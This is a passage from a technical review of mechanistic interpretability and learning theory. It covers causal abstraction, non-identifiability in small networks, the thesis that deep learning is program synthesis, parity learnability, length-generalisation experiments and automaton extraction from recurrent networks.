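The reason is much the same as in Chalmers's example of the recorded inputs. If every input produces a different hidden state, that state is in effect a record of the input, and a sufficiently flexible map can read any variable off it. Because every output is reachable, the map can also make each swap lead to the output the algorithm would give. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses this theorem as a new version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments. Philosophers had assumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would block such arguments, but they do not block this one if any map is allowed.

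Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether those that exist in theory can be found in practice. Their first task gives a network four short lists of numbers and asks whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks the two equalities separately fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the two results. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and the most complex map scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

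They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four model sizes, only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet a non-linear map could align the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, which could not do the task at all. (The theorem itself covers only networks that solve the task.)

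In these cases the map seems to have learned the task itself, using the network as little more than a record of the sentence. Another test by Sutter and colleagues supports this explanation. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. If it had found a variable the model really used for word order, it should have worked with the new names too. Some alignments were hard to learn. On the task with four lists, an algorithm that copies the first list to an intermediate variable stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with all the maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

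### Many explanations for one small network

Ruling out elaborate maps may still leave more than one explanation of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1.

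The researchers first searched for circuits that still gave the right answer when the rest of the network was removed. They found 85, and on average they could label each circuit's units as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They then started from two algorithms instead and found 159 ways to align them with the network that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

The same unit can be read as computing different things. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", which uses the intermediate values "a or b" and "a and b". Suppose a unit holds the sum of the two bits, which is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "a or b" if we count both 1 and 2 as true, and "a and b" if we count only 2 as true, and nothing in the unit gives us a reason to prefer either reading.

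As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

These numbers are partly due to XOR's simplicity. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there are only 16 ways to choose the two inputs for a swap, and few chances for a wrong explanation to fail. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. The number of explanations fell when they trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits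 in its last few layers alone, so the problem is not confined to logic gates.

### Three ways to respond

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. Each unit begins by adding up weighted activations, so the next layer can use a linearly stored variable immediately. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the fit of linear maps also improved roughly in line with the model's own performance during training, while the most complex map fitted from the start. But Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss these. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network and by testing the maps on new names or numbers. If a map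 does as well on random weights, its score is no evidence about what training produced.

Simplicity is another possible criterion, applied either to the map or to the explanation. Researchers have long debated how to weigh accuracy against complexity in probes, small models trained to read information from activations, and Sutter and colleagues note that this debate was never settled. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would single out one explanation even in their tiny networks. They ask whether we should reject an explanation because it uses one more unit than an entirely different one. They think stricter causal tests are more promising, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify each part it leaves out.

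Researchers could instead accept several explanations of the same network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Two explanations of a network may likewise both be acceptable if they are equally good for predicting or changing its behaviour. This is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the network will keep working on unfamiliar inputs, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others.

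In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same method without choosing an explanation of how either works. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two models use the same method, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants. The score is 1 when a model is closer to the other model as often as it is closer to its own variant, and 0 when it is always closer to its own variant.

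They first tried this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. Pairs of models with the same method scored high. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

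If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one that works the same way. But the method still relies on a linear measure of similarity, and for the language models it needed circuits that other researchers had already found. Someone would also have to work out what algorithm the small model uses.

### One program, several algorithms

Under Seiller's definition, one program normally implements many algorithms. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph of steps, each labelled with an operation on data. A program implements the algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each step with a smaller program that performs the step's operation.

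Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor has a step that finds the remainder when one number is divided by another. The algorithm can specify this step as a single operation or as repeated subtraction, which for 17 and 5 gives 17, 12, 7 and finally the remainder, 2. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the single-operation version, but the reverse is false because a program could use long division instead. Algorithms can therefore be ordered from more to less detailed, and a program that implements one also implements all the less detailed versions of it.

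This removes some apparent conflicts between explanations, because two researchers who describe the same network at different levels of detail can both be right. It does not help with the unit that computes either "or" or "and", because neither reading is a more detailed version of the other. Seiller's definition also requires an exact match between program and algorithm, though he suggests that future work could allow some error. Trained networks would need that allowance, since their activations rarely match an algorithm's values perfectly.

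### Learning speed as evidence

Morrison doubts that researchers will find in most networks parts that correspond to the steps of an algorithm, perhaps because few networks have such parts. He proposes instead that a network's algorithm depends on how quickly it learns other tasks, because a network can learn a new task faster if it needs fewer changes to its current method.

| Current method | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
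|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | one | two |
| 2(x + 1) | two, to get 4(x + ½) | one, to get 4(x + 1) |
| four memorised answers | four | four |

Morrison trained two networks of the same shape, with different initial weights, on the outputs of 2x + 2. He then trained both on three pairs of new tasks like the pair in the table. One network was faster to learn the tasks that fit 2(x + 1), and the other was faster to learn the tasks that fit 2x + 2. On his definition, the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but may implement 2(x + 1), and the reverse is true of the second. Learning speed therefore distinguishes these two methods, although swapping intermediate values cannot.

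Two networks are not much evidence, and learning speed can depend on other things. Moving from 2x + 2 to 4x + 2 changes the four outputs by 2, 4, 6 and 8, while moving to 4x + 4 changes them by 4, 6, 8 and 10. A network might learn 4x + 2 faster because its outputs have to change less. This could explain the second network's results, but not the first's.

Morrison accepts that, under his proposal, a network's algorithm depends partly on its learning rule and training data. Two copies of a network could then implement different algorithms if they are later trained differently, even though they now perform identical calculations on every input. That is hard to accept if the aim is to explain how a finished network gets its answers. Learning speed may be more useful as a clue to how a network organises its calculations than as a definition of its algorithm.

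### Algorithms as approximations

Some philosophers and scientists think it is a mistake to look for an exact algorithm. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that symbolic rules describe networks roughly as Newton's mechanics describes a quantum world. The rules work well for many purposes, but the exact laws apply to the activations. Paul Churchland described thinking as transforming one long list of activations into another, which requires no operations on symbols. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that a short piece of code can specify how a network learns, but the trained weights may have no similarly short description. Morrison counts Lillicrap, Kording, and Patricia and Paul Churchland among those who deny that we can understand networks in terms of algorithms.

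That denial is too strong as a general claim, because researchers have recovered precise methods from some small networks, such as the transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Smolensky's view is compatible with these cases. It also fits the theory of causal abstraction, which has a version for approximate matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects this with a familiar question in the philosophy of science, namely when an approximation explains something better than a more accurate account does.

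The LSTM that learned to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's was right about strings of 200 a's and 200 b's, which were longer than any in its training. Describing the network as a counter explains this success in one sentence, while the full list of weights does not explain it. But someone who knew only that description would have expected the network to keep working at 10,000 of each letter, and it began making errors above 256.

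## Whether training searches for programs

Most settings of a network's weights have no short description, so trained networks will contain readable algorithms only if training favours them. Some researchers believe it does, because they see training as a search for programs.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks, has long described a network's weights as its program. In 1997 he applied this idea literally in a system that searched for short, fast programs that write out a network's weights. In one test, a network had to learn from three examples how to count which of its 100 inputs were on. The search found a program that set every weight to 1, which gives the correct count for every possible input pattern. Gradient descent would not have found this solution, because it never changes the weight of an input that is off in all three examples.

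Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the idea to ordinary training. If training a feed-forward network is optimisation over functions, he wrote, "training recurrent nets is optimization over programs". He had just mentioned that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, but warned against reading too much into this. His 2017 essay *Software 2.0* extended the idea to all neural networks. It describes a programmer as choosing one point in the space of programs, whereas someone who trains a network chooses an architecture, which defines a region of that space, and lets a computer search it. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), a summary of one of his talks, adds that gradient descent can search this region efficiently because it is continuous.

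Every setting of the weights is trivially a program, so the thesis is interesting only if it also includes the claim that training is more likely to produce some programs than others.

### Furman's argument

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman hypothesizes that training searches for programs. He says many researchers at leading AI companies already hold this view but rarely write it down in full. His argument has five steps.

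1. A computer could in principle simulate any physical process, so there are programs behind the data that we collect about the world.
2. The ideal way to learn from such data is to consider every program that fits them and to favour the short ones.
3. Networks of practical size can represent a wide range of efficient programs.
4. A preference for simple programs would explain why trained networks work on new data and why they resemble one another. In a few cases, researchers have also found an algorithm in the weights.
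5. Training is therefore probably a practical approximation to the ideal in step 2.

Furman defines a program as simple pieces with few inputs each, because different models of computation share this structure. A Turing machine reads one cell at a time, and a logic gate takes two or three bits. A commenter pointed out that a single Boolean circuit accepts inputs of only one length and so is not Turing-complete. Furman agreed that the right comparison is with a family of circuits, one for each input length, that a single procedure can produce.

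The ideal in step 2 is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives each program that fits the data a weight of 2^(−k), where k is the program's length in bits. Suppose the data are 0101010101. One program repeats 01 forever, and another prints these ten digits and then only ones. If the first takes 10 bits and the second 25, the first gets 2^15, or 32,768, times as much weight, so the method gives a high probability that the next digit is 0.

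Solomonoff induction's total prediction error is guaranteed to exceed that of any computable predictor by no more than a constant, which depends on the predictor's complexity and not on the data. But no computer can run it, because no algorithm can tell which programs will ever produce an output, and even approximate versions take exponential time. An earlier forum dialogue, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, suggests that fitting a large function with gradient descent may amount to a "bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction. The speaker who proposes this admits that his derivation involves a lot of hand waving.

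### Approximation, generalisation and convergence

Furman considers the algorithms researchers have found in weights the strongest evidence for his thesis. He accepts that such clear cases are rare, so he adds three kinds of indirect evidence.

The first is that networks of practical size work at all. A well-known theorem shows that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, but the number of units it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For arbitrary functions with r derivatives and d inputs, any approximation method whose parameters depend continuously on the function needs roughly ε^(−d/r) parameters to keep the error below ε. With two derivatives and an error of 0.1, that is 100,000 parameters for 10 inputs and 10^100 for 200. Networks handle images with far more than 200 inputs, so the functions they learn must be unusually structured. Furman thinks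 these functions are structured like programs, because a polynomial-size network can compute any function that a polynomial-size Boolean circuit can.

The advantage of deep networks over shallow ones gives this view some support. Two ReLU units can compute a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, rising from 0 to 1 and then falling back to 0. Repeating the fold 20 times gives a zigzag with 2^20 (about a million) straight pieces, which a deep network can compute with 40 units. A network with one hidden layer needs about a million units, because each unit adds at most one bend. Furman notes that the functions for which depth helps this much tend to be built step by step, as programs are. He also accepts that other kinds of structure could explain why networks need so few parameters. This evidence is about what networks can express and doesn't show what training finds.

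The second kind of evidence is a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on either real or random labels. The networks fitted both almost perfectly, but only those trained on real labels did well on new images. On Furman's account, training found a simple program for the real labels but had to use something like a lookup table for the random ones. This would also explain why larger networks often generalise better even though they have more room to memorise.

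However, the experiment does not distinguish his thesis from weaker ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new image by finding the most similar training image. It stores every example and does not search for a program, yet it also fits random labels perfectly and does better than chance with real ones. Its success with real labels requires only that similar images usually have the same label.

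Furman's third kind of evidence is that networks with different architectures often develop similar representations. A simple linear map can often convert the activations of one image model into those of another, and the first layers of many vision networks detect edges much as cells in the visual cortex of primates do. Furman suggests that the networks are converging on a small set of effective programs, though he adds that gradient descent itself may lead them to similar solutions. However, the Pythia and GPT-2 models that Sun and Toneva compared seem to complete the same sentences by different methods.

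### Discrete programs and continuous weights

Furman concedes two gaps in his argument. The first is that programs are discrete while weights are continuous. Consider a network that computes

y = 2x + w·ReLU(x − 3)

When w is 0, the network doubles its input. When w is 1, it also applies a special rule to inputs above 3. The output changes smoothly as w rises from 0 to 1, and it is hard to say when the special rule becomes part of the program. Furman concludes that the thesis needs a mathematical account of a space of programs within the space of weights, which nobody has yet provided.

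The second gap is that no one has yet explained why gradient descent would find short programs. Program length does not appear in the error that training reduces, and known methods of searching through all programs take exponential time. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favoured the general method over memorised answers. Furman doubts that this explanation extends far beyond such cases.

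He looks for a solution to both problems in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory studies degenerate settings of the weights, where some change to the weights leaves the network's function unchanged. The example above is degenerate at w = 0, where the special rule is switched off. Changing the rule's threshold from 3 to 5 or 50 makes no difference there, but it does at nearby settings where the rule is on. Degeneracies like this might mark where one program ends and another begins.

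They could also create a preference for simple programs. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its error is a² + b². The error is below 0.0001 only inside a circle of area about 0.0003. If b belongs to a unit that never switches on, the error is just a², which is below 0.0001 on a strip 0.02 wide. With b between −1 and 1, the strip's area is 0.04, more than 100 times the circle's. As the error limit ε shrinks, the circle's area shrinks in proportion to ε and the strip's in proportion to √ε. The exponents, 1 and ½, are called local learning coefficients, and a lower one means a more degenerate solution.

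A Bayesian learner assigns probability to every setting of the weights, with more going to settings that fit the data better. If two regions of weight space fit n examples equally well but one has a learning coefficient lower by 1, that region gets roughly n times as much probability. The learner can therefore favor simpler solutions without any explicit reward for simplicity, because many more settings of the weights produce them.

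This part of the theory covers Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. In a reply to a commenter, Furman suggests that gradient descent also favours degenerate solutions. The gradient vanishes in directions that do not affect the function, which he suggests makes these solutions hard to leave. He also speculates that programs with shared parts may lie close together in the space of weights, with simple programs on the way to more complex ones. Training could then build a program piece by piece instead of searching through all of them. A program with a low coefficient is not necessarily short. In one toy setting, the coefficient partly reflects how well a program corrects errors as it runs, and error correction can make a program longer.

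### Objections from readers

Furman's readers disagreed about whether his claim was wrong, obvious or badly stated. One of them, Artemy, argued that a network with its weights is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture are programs of the same length. Artemy concluded that training cannot favour shorter programs, and that the claim should be that it favours simple functions. Furman replied that there is an effective program between the weights and the function. Two settings of the weights may compute the same function in different ways, and gradient descent will then change them differently. A network with many dead units also carries out a much smaller computation than one would expect from its number of weights.

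This reply makes the thesis more relevant to reading weights, since different methods can compute the same function. But it relies on the idea of an effective program, which Furman has not yet defined. Artemy also pointed out that the choice of architecture and the use of altered copies of training images affect how well networks generalise, which would be surprising if a universal preference for simplicity were the main reason they generalise.

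Another reader, who had a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory, first thought the essay's only claim was that programs are fancy curves. Furman answered that polynomial regression also fits curves but searches a narrow class of functions chosen in advance, whereas deep learning seems to search nearly all efficient programs and still find solutions. The reader then wondered who would deny this. He expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, though not the simplest, and to be about as modular as living things, with "a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". If he is right, training may find programs that are much harder to read than the ones people write.

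Another problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A complicated task becomes simple in a language that has a built-in command for it. One commenter said that researchers have long worked on this problem without solving it. In a neural network, the architecture acts as the language, so a task that is simple for one architecture may be complicated for another.

### Small networks that training cannot find

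The thesis can also be tested without relying on its definitions. If training favours short programs, it should find a short program when one fits the data perfectly, but the example of parity shows that it may not.

A parity rule looks at a hidden subset of the positions in an n-bit string and outputs 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. A small network can compute any such rule, and about n random examples are usually enough to identify it. For example, if n is 3 and the inputs 100, 110 and 011 all give 1, the first input shows that position 1 is in the subset. The second then shows that position 2 is not, and the third that position 3 is. The same kind of elimination remains fast with more bits.

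Gradient descent works only if partly right guesses score better than completely wrong ones. With parity they don't, because any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that includes 49 of the 50 correct positions is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss.

For any function with outputs between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parity rules on n bits add up to at most 1. Its typical correlation with a randomly chosen rule is therefore at most 2^(−n/2), which is about one in 33 million for n = 50. The part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is about this small. Estimating the gradient from N examples introduces a random error of about 1/√N, so this part exceeds the error only with around 2^50 (a million billion) examples.

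*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) turns this kind of reasoning into a proof that networks of any polynomial size fail to learn parity when their initial weights are random and training includes some noise. It also shows that carefully chosen initial weights make parity learnable. The failure therefore comes from the search method and the initial weights together, not from a lack of expressive power.

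Training can succeed if the subset is small. A commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* explained that networks can learn the parity of k hidden bits out of n in roughly n^k steps, because the first gradients contain a weak signal about which bits are the right ones. This signal weakens exponentially as k grows. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 subsets of three but about 10 billion of ten. The same commenter recalled an experiment in which networks had to combine the answers to k simple image questions by parity. Training stopped working at around k = 4 when the networks were given only the final answer, but worked up to k = 20 when they were also given the answers to the separate questions.

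LSTMs often learn ordinary parity, in which every bit counts. This is easier than learning parity over a hidden subset because there is no subset to find and the training data usually include short strings or labels after each bit. The parity of one or two bits is easy to learn, and a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so a solution for two bits can work for 200.

The order of learning can matter in other tasks too. Suppose a score adds the parity of bit 1, the parity of bits 1 and 2, and the parity of bits 1 to 3. A network can learn which bits matter one at a time, because each term builds on the one before. If the score contains only the last term, the network must find all three at once. Furman cites research on this effect and notes that a Bayesian learner would not depend on the order in this way.

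Furman's favourite example is the pseudorandom function, which a short program can compute but whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A network can contain one, but no training method that runs in polynomial time can learn it from examples, because such a method would break modern cryptography. Furman therefore accepts that gradient descent differs from Solomonoff induction, and guesses that a Bayesian account might be about 80 per cent of the explanation. This leaves the narrower thesis that training may favour simple programs it can reach through a series of partial successes, which excludes some very short programs.

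### The Chomsky hierarchy experiments

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested which algorithms training finds for a wide range of tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages rank lowest, followed by context-free languages, which need a stack, and context-sensitive languages, which need a tape no longer than a fixed multiple of the input.

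"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" reports training 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using inputs of up to 40 symbols, and testing them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols, which a lookup table could not handle. The models included standard architectures and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. An architecture counted as generalising on a task if its best run had an average accuracy of at least 90 per cent.

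| Architecture | Regular tasks passed (of 4) | Context-free tasks passed (of 4) | Context-sensitive tasks passed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The exceptions are tasks with simple solutions. The context-sensitive task that the LSTM and the transformer passed was sorting symbols from a small alphabet, which requires only a count of each symbol. The one regular task the transformer passed was deciding whether the number of changes between a and b in a string is even. This is equivalent to checking whether the first and last symbols match, so the transformer does not have to follow the string step by step.

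Many networks that failed had learned the training lengths perfectly, and more data or longer training did not help. Some of these failures are weak evidence about the search for programs, because a simple recurrent network cannot store a long string, so training has no correct program to find. The transformer's failure on parity, where it scored close to chance, is stronger evidence, because some setting of its weights would compute parity at all the tested lengths, given enough precision.

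The original results partly reflect how the transformers represented positions, not only which algorithms training prefers. Transformers receive a code for each position, and those trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols had never seen the codes for later positions. When Anian Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) chose the codes at random from a much larger range during training, accuracy on longer inputs rose by 12 percentage points on average.

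### When the exact solution scores worse

Training may also miss the correct program because the training objective favors other weights. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024) built by hand an LSTM that handles the language aⁿbⁿ exactly, and found that its weights were not an optimum of the usual training objectives. Even training that started from those weights could therefore move away from them.

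For example, suppose a source writes each string by adding another a with probability 0.7 and moving on to the b's with probability 0.3, and the longest string in the training data has 20 a's. The exact network gives the first b after those 20 a's a probability of 0.3, which adds log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits, to its error. A network that has learned "never more than 20 a's" gives that b a probability of 1 and adds no error, so it fits the data better even though the language has no such limit.

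Standard penalties for complexity did not solve the problem. They penalise large weights, but a large weight is not necessarily complicated. A small weight such as 0.0371 can take more digits to write than a large one such as 100. Exact counting in an LSTM requires large weights because the gates must be very close to 0 or 1.

Lan and colleagues instead used minimum description length, which minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to describe the data with its help. A special rule for strings of 20 a's then improves the total only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the description of the network. The exact network was an optimum of this objective. Lan, Chemla and Katzir had used the same objective in earlier work with Michal Geyer to find small recurrent networks that they could prove correct for strings of any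 length. But the objective does not change smoothly with the weights, so instead of gradient descent they had to use an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best networks.

Producing these networks comes closest to the program search that the thesis describes, because the objective explicitly rewards short descriptions. It required a different objective and search method from those of ordinary training, which suggests that ordinary training does not reliably perform such a search.

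### Short RASP programs and longer inputs

Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a more specific version of the thesis that is easier to test. They conjecture that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on a task if a short program in RASP-L solves it for every length. RASP-L is a version of RASP that restricts arithmetic on positions, which is hard for transformers to learn. The conjecture also requires the training data to be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

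Copying illustrates the conjecture. Suppose a transformer must copy "d b a c". After writing b, it can find b in the original and write the next symbol, a. This rule is a short RASP-L program, and it works for any length if no symbol repeats. With "a b a c", the rule fails because the symbol after a could be b or c. The transformer has to keep track of its position instead, which takes a more complicated program. In the experiments, transformers extended copying to longer strings when all symbols were different but not when symbols could repeat.

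Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs, since 499 + 500 is 999 but 499 + 501 is 1,000. If the transformer writes the last digit first, it only has to carry one digit at a time. With this order and labels showing which digits belong together, transformers could add longer numbers than those in training. Transformers could also compute the parity of longer strings than those in training when they could write down intermediate results with similar labels.

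The successful changes are good evidence for the conjecture, because it predicted in advance what would help. Its weakness is that researchers have to write the RASP-L programs themselves, and failing to find a short program for a task does not prove that none exists.

Xinting Huang and colleagues (2025), including Zhou, replaced this judgement with a theorem. They used C-RASP, a formal language whose programs count the positions with some property and compare the counts. A one-line C-RASP program can compute majority, which is whether there are more ones than zeros, but no C-RASP program can compute parity. They proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner will eventually be right at every length. This learner chooses, among all transformers that fit the shorter inputs, one that minimises a particular measure of complexity. In experiments with training inputs of up to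 50 symbols and tests of up to 150, whether a task had a C-RASP program predicted quite well whether transformers could handle the longer inputs. The theorem does not show that gradient descent behaves like the idealised learner, so the link to real training still depends on those experiments.

A finite-state machine can compute parity with two states but cannot compute majority, while for a transformer that has to handle longer inputs, majority is easy and parity is hard. So if training favors simple programs, it must favor programs that are simple in terms of the architecture's own operations. Someone reading a transformer's weights should therefore expect to find counts and comparisons more often than the transitions of a small automaton.

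Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin (2024) offer a reason why transformers have trouble learning parity. Changing any single input bit changes the parity, and they prove that transformers with such sensitive outputs occupy isolated points in weight space, where small changes to the weights ruin the result. In terms of singular learning theory, very few settings of the weights compute parity, even though the algorithm has a short description.

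### Measuring learnability by intervention

Comparing how well networks learn different tasks is hard because tasks that are rare in the training data often differ from common ones in other ways. To address this, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, generated text from probabilistic automata. They developed a way to produce a set of strings that together use a chosen part of the automaton an exact number of times. This let them vary how often one task appeared in the training data without changing the automaton.

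Their first automaton generates either a string of a's or a string with an odd number of b's. Making the second kind rarer also changes the average string length, so a simple comparison could not show whether a network did badly at parity because it had trained on few examples or for some other reason. When the researchers controlled the number of examples and increased it, the LSTM's error in the "odd" state fell to about a tenth of the transformer's, which levelled off. The networks trained on the automaton's exact probabilities instead of sampled symbols, and the researchers kept the best of ten runs for each architecture, so noisy labels or an unlucky run are unlikely to explain the difference.

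In a second experiment, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. When they compared how often a symbol occurred with how well networks had learned it, more examples seemed to make learning worse, up to about 250 occurrences. When they set the number of occurrences themselves, more examples reduced the error from the start. The false trend arose because the automata that naturally produced a symbol rarely were also easier to learn. They warn that studies of natural language face the same problem, since real tasks overlap and their frequency is hard to separate from their difficulty.

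## Automata read out of trained networks

If a recurrent network has learned a regular language, its hidden states should correspond in some way to the states of an automaton. Around 1990, several research groups began looking for this correspondence in order to extract automata from trained networks.

### Cutting up the space of hidden states

Giles, Miller and colleagues described an early and influential four-step method in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

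1. Train a recurrent network to accept the strings of a regular language and reject all others.
2. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of hidden states into q^N cells.
3. Starting from the network's initial hidden state, try every symbol and record which cell it leads to. Do the same from each new cell until no more appear.
4. Treat the cells as the states of an automaton, and merge those that give the same results for every continuation of the input.

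The parity network with the two units u and v is small enough to work through by hand. Three intervals for each unit give nine cells, but the network enters only three of them.

| Hidden state (u, v) | Output | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | reject | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | accept | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | reject | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The states (0, 0) and (2, 1) have the same output and the same transitions, so step 4 merges them and leaves the two-state parity machine.

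A bad partition of the hidden states can produce the wrong automaton. Suppose we split them only by whether u is below 0.5, which puts (1, 0) and (2, 1) in the same cell. The method continues from the first hidden state to reach each cell. Here that is (1, 0), from which both symbols lead back into the same cell. The extracted automaton therefore accepts every string that contains a 1, including 11, which the network rejects.

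Many early experiments used seven small languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The fourth contains every string of bits without three 0s in a row, and its minimal automaton has four states. Giles and colleagues extracted automata from a four-unit network as it learned this language. The number of states rose at first and then fell. Once the network had learned the language, every partition of its state space that they tried gave a four-state automaton after they merged equivalent states.

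They also tried a language they did not know. A program generated a random ten-state automaton, and they trained two networks with 6 hidden units and two with 10 on its first 1,000 strings, which three of the four learned. Most cuts gave automata that appeared only once and usually had more than 100 states, but one ten-state automaton came from two different networks, and from one of them at three values of q. They correctly guessed that this was the automaton the program had generated.

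### Automata that do better than their networks

The networks in that experiment misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1 per cent. The extracted automaton classified strings of every length correctly.

Omlin and Giles studied this effect in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). For each of five training sets, they trained 25 networks with eight hidden units. They extracted automata with values of q from 2 to 10 and kept those that classified every training string correctly. The table gives average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

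| Training strings | Networks | Smallest automaton | Other automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Omlin and Giles write that the smallest automaton always did better than the network. Their averages support this for long strings, but with 100 training strings, the two were level at about 38 per cent on strings of up to 15 symbols.

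The network does worse on long strings because its activations drift slightly with each symbol, while an automaton is always in exactly one of its states. Choosing the smallest automaton also favours simple rules, which ordinary training does not do directly. The automaton is therefore useful for identifying the language but less useful for understanding the network, because it is right on 99.98 per cent of long strings and cannot predict the 4.59 per cent that the network gets wrong.

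### Kolen's objection

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, objected that these methods can produce an automaton even when the network does not work like one. Two hidden states count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. The cells group nearby hidden states, but in some systems nearby states later move apart.

One of Kolen's examples doubles a number at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Two numbers that start one millionth apart are about a quarter apart after 18 steps. He also describes a network with three hidden units and no input that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from a thousand hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some produced A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network can reach.

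Hidden states from the same cell eventually separate in such a network, and smaller cells only delay this. The extracted machine's transitions therefore seem random. A deterministic machine with very many states would look much the same, and Kolen thinks telling the two apart is probably intractable.

He also argues that the kind of machine an observer finds can depend on how they measure the system. One example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. If we record at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right, we get a run of r's followed by a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. The strings produced by wheels of all speeds form a context-free language, which needs a stack. If we divide the circle into three regions instead of two, the strings form a context-sensitive language, although the wheels have not changed.

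The wheel is a weaker argument against extraction than the chaotic network. With two regions, a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, so the stack is needed only to describe the collection of all wheels. A network trained to accept or reject strings also has a fixed output, so the choice of cells cannot change which strings it accepts. A poor choice of cells may give the wrong automaton, but comparing the automaton with the network on new strings can reveal this. Kolen did not object to extraction as engineering, where someone trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network.

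### When the states are stable

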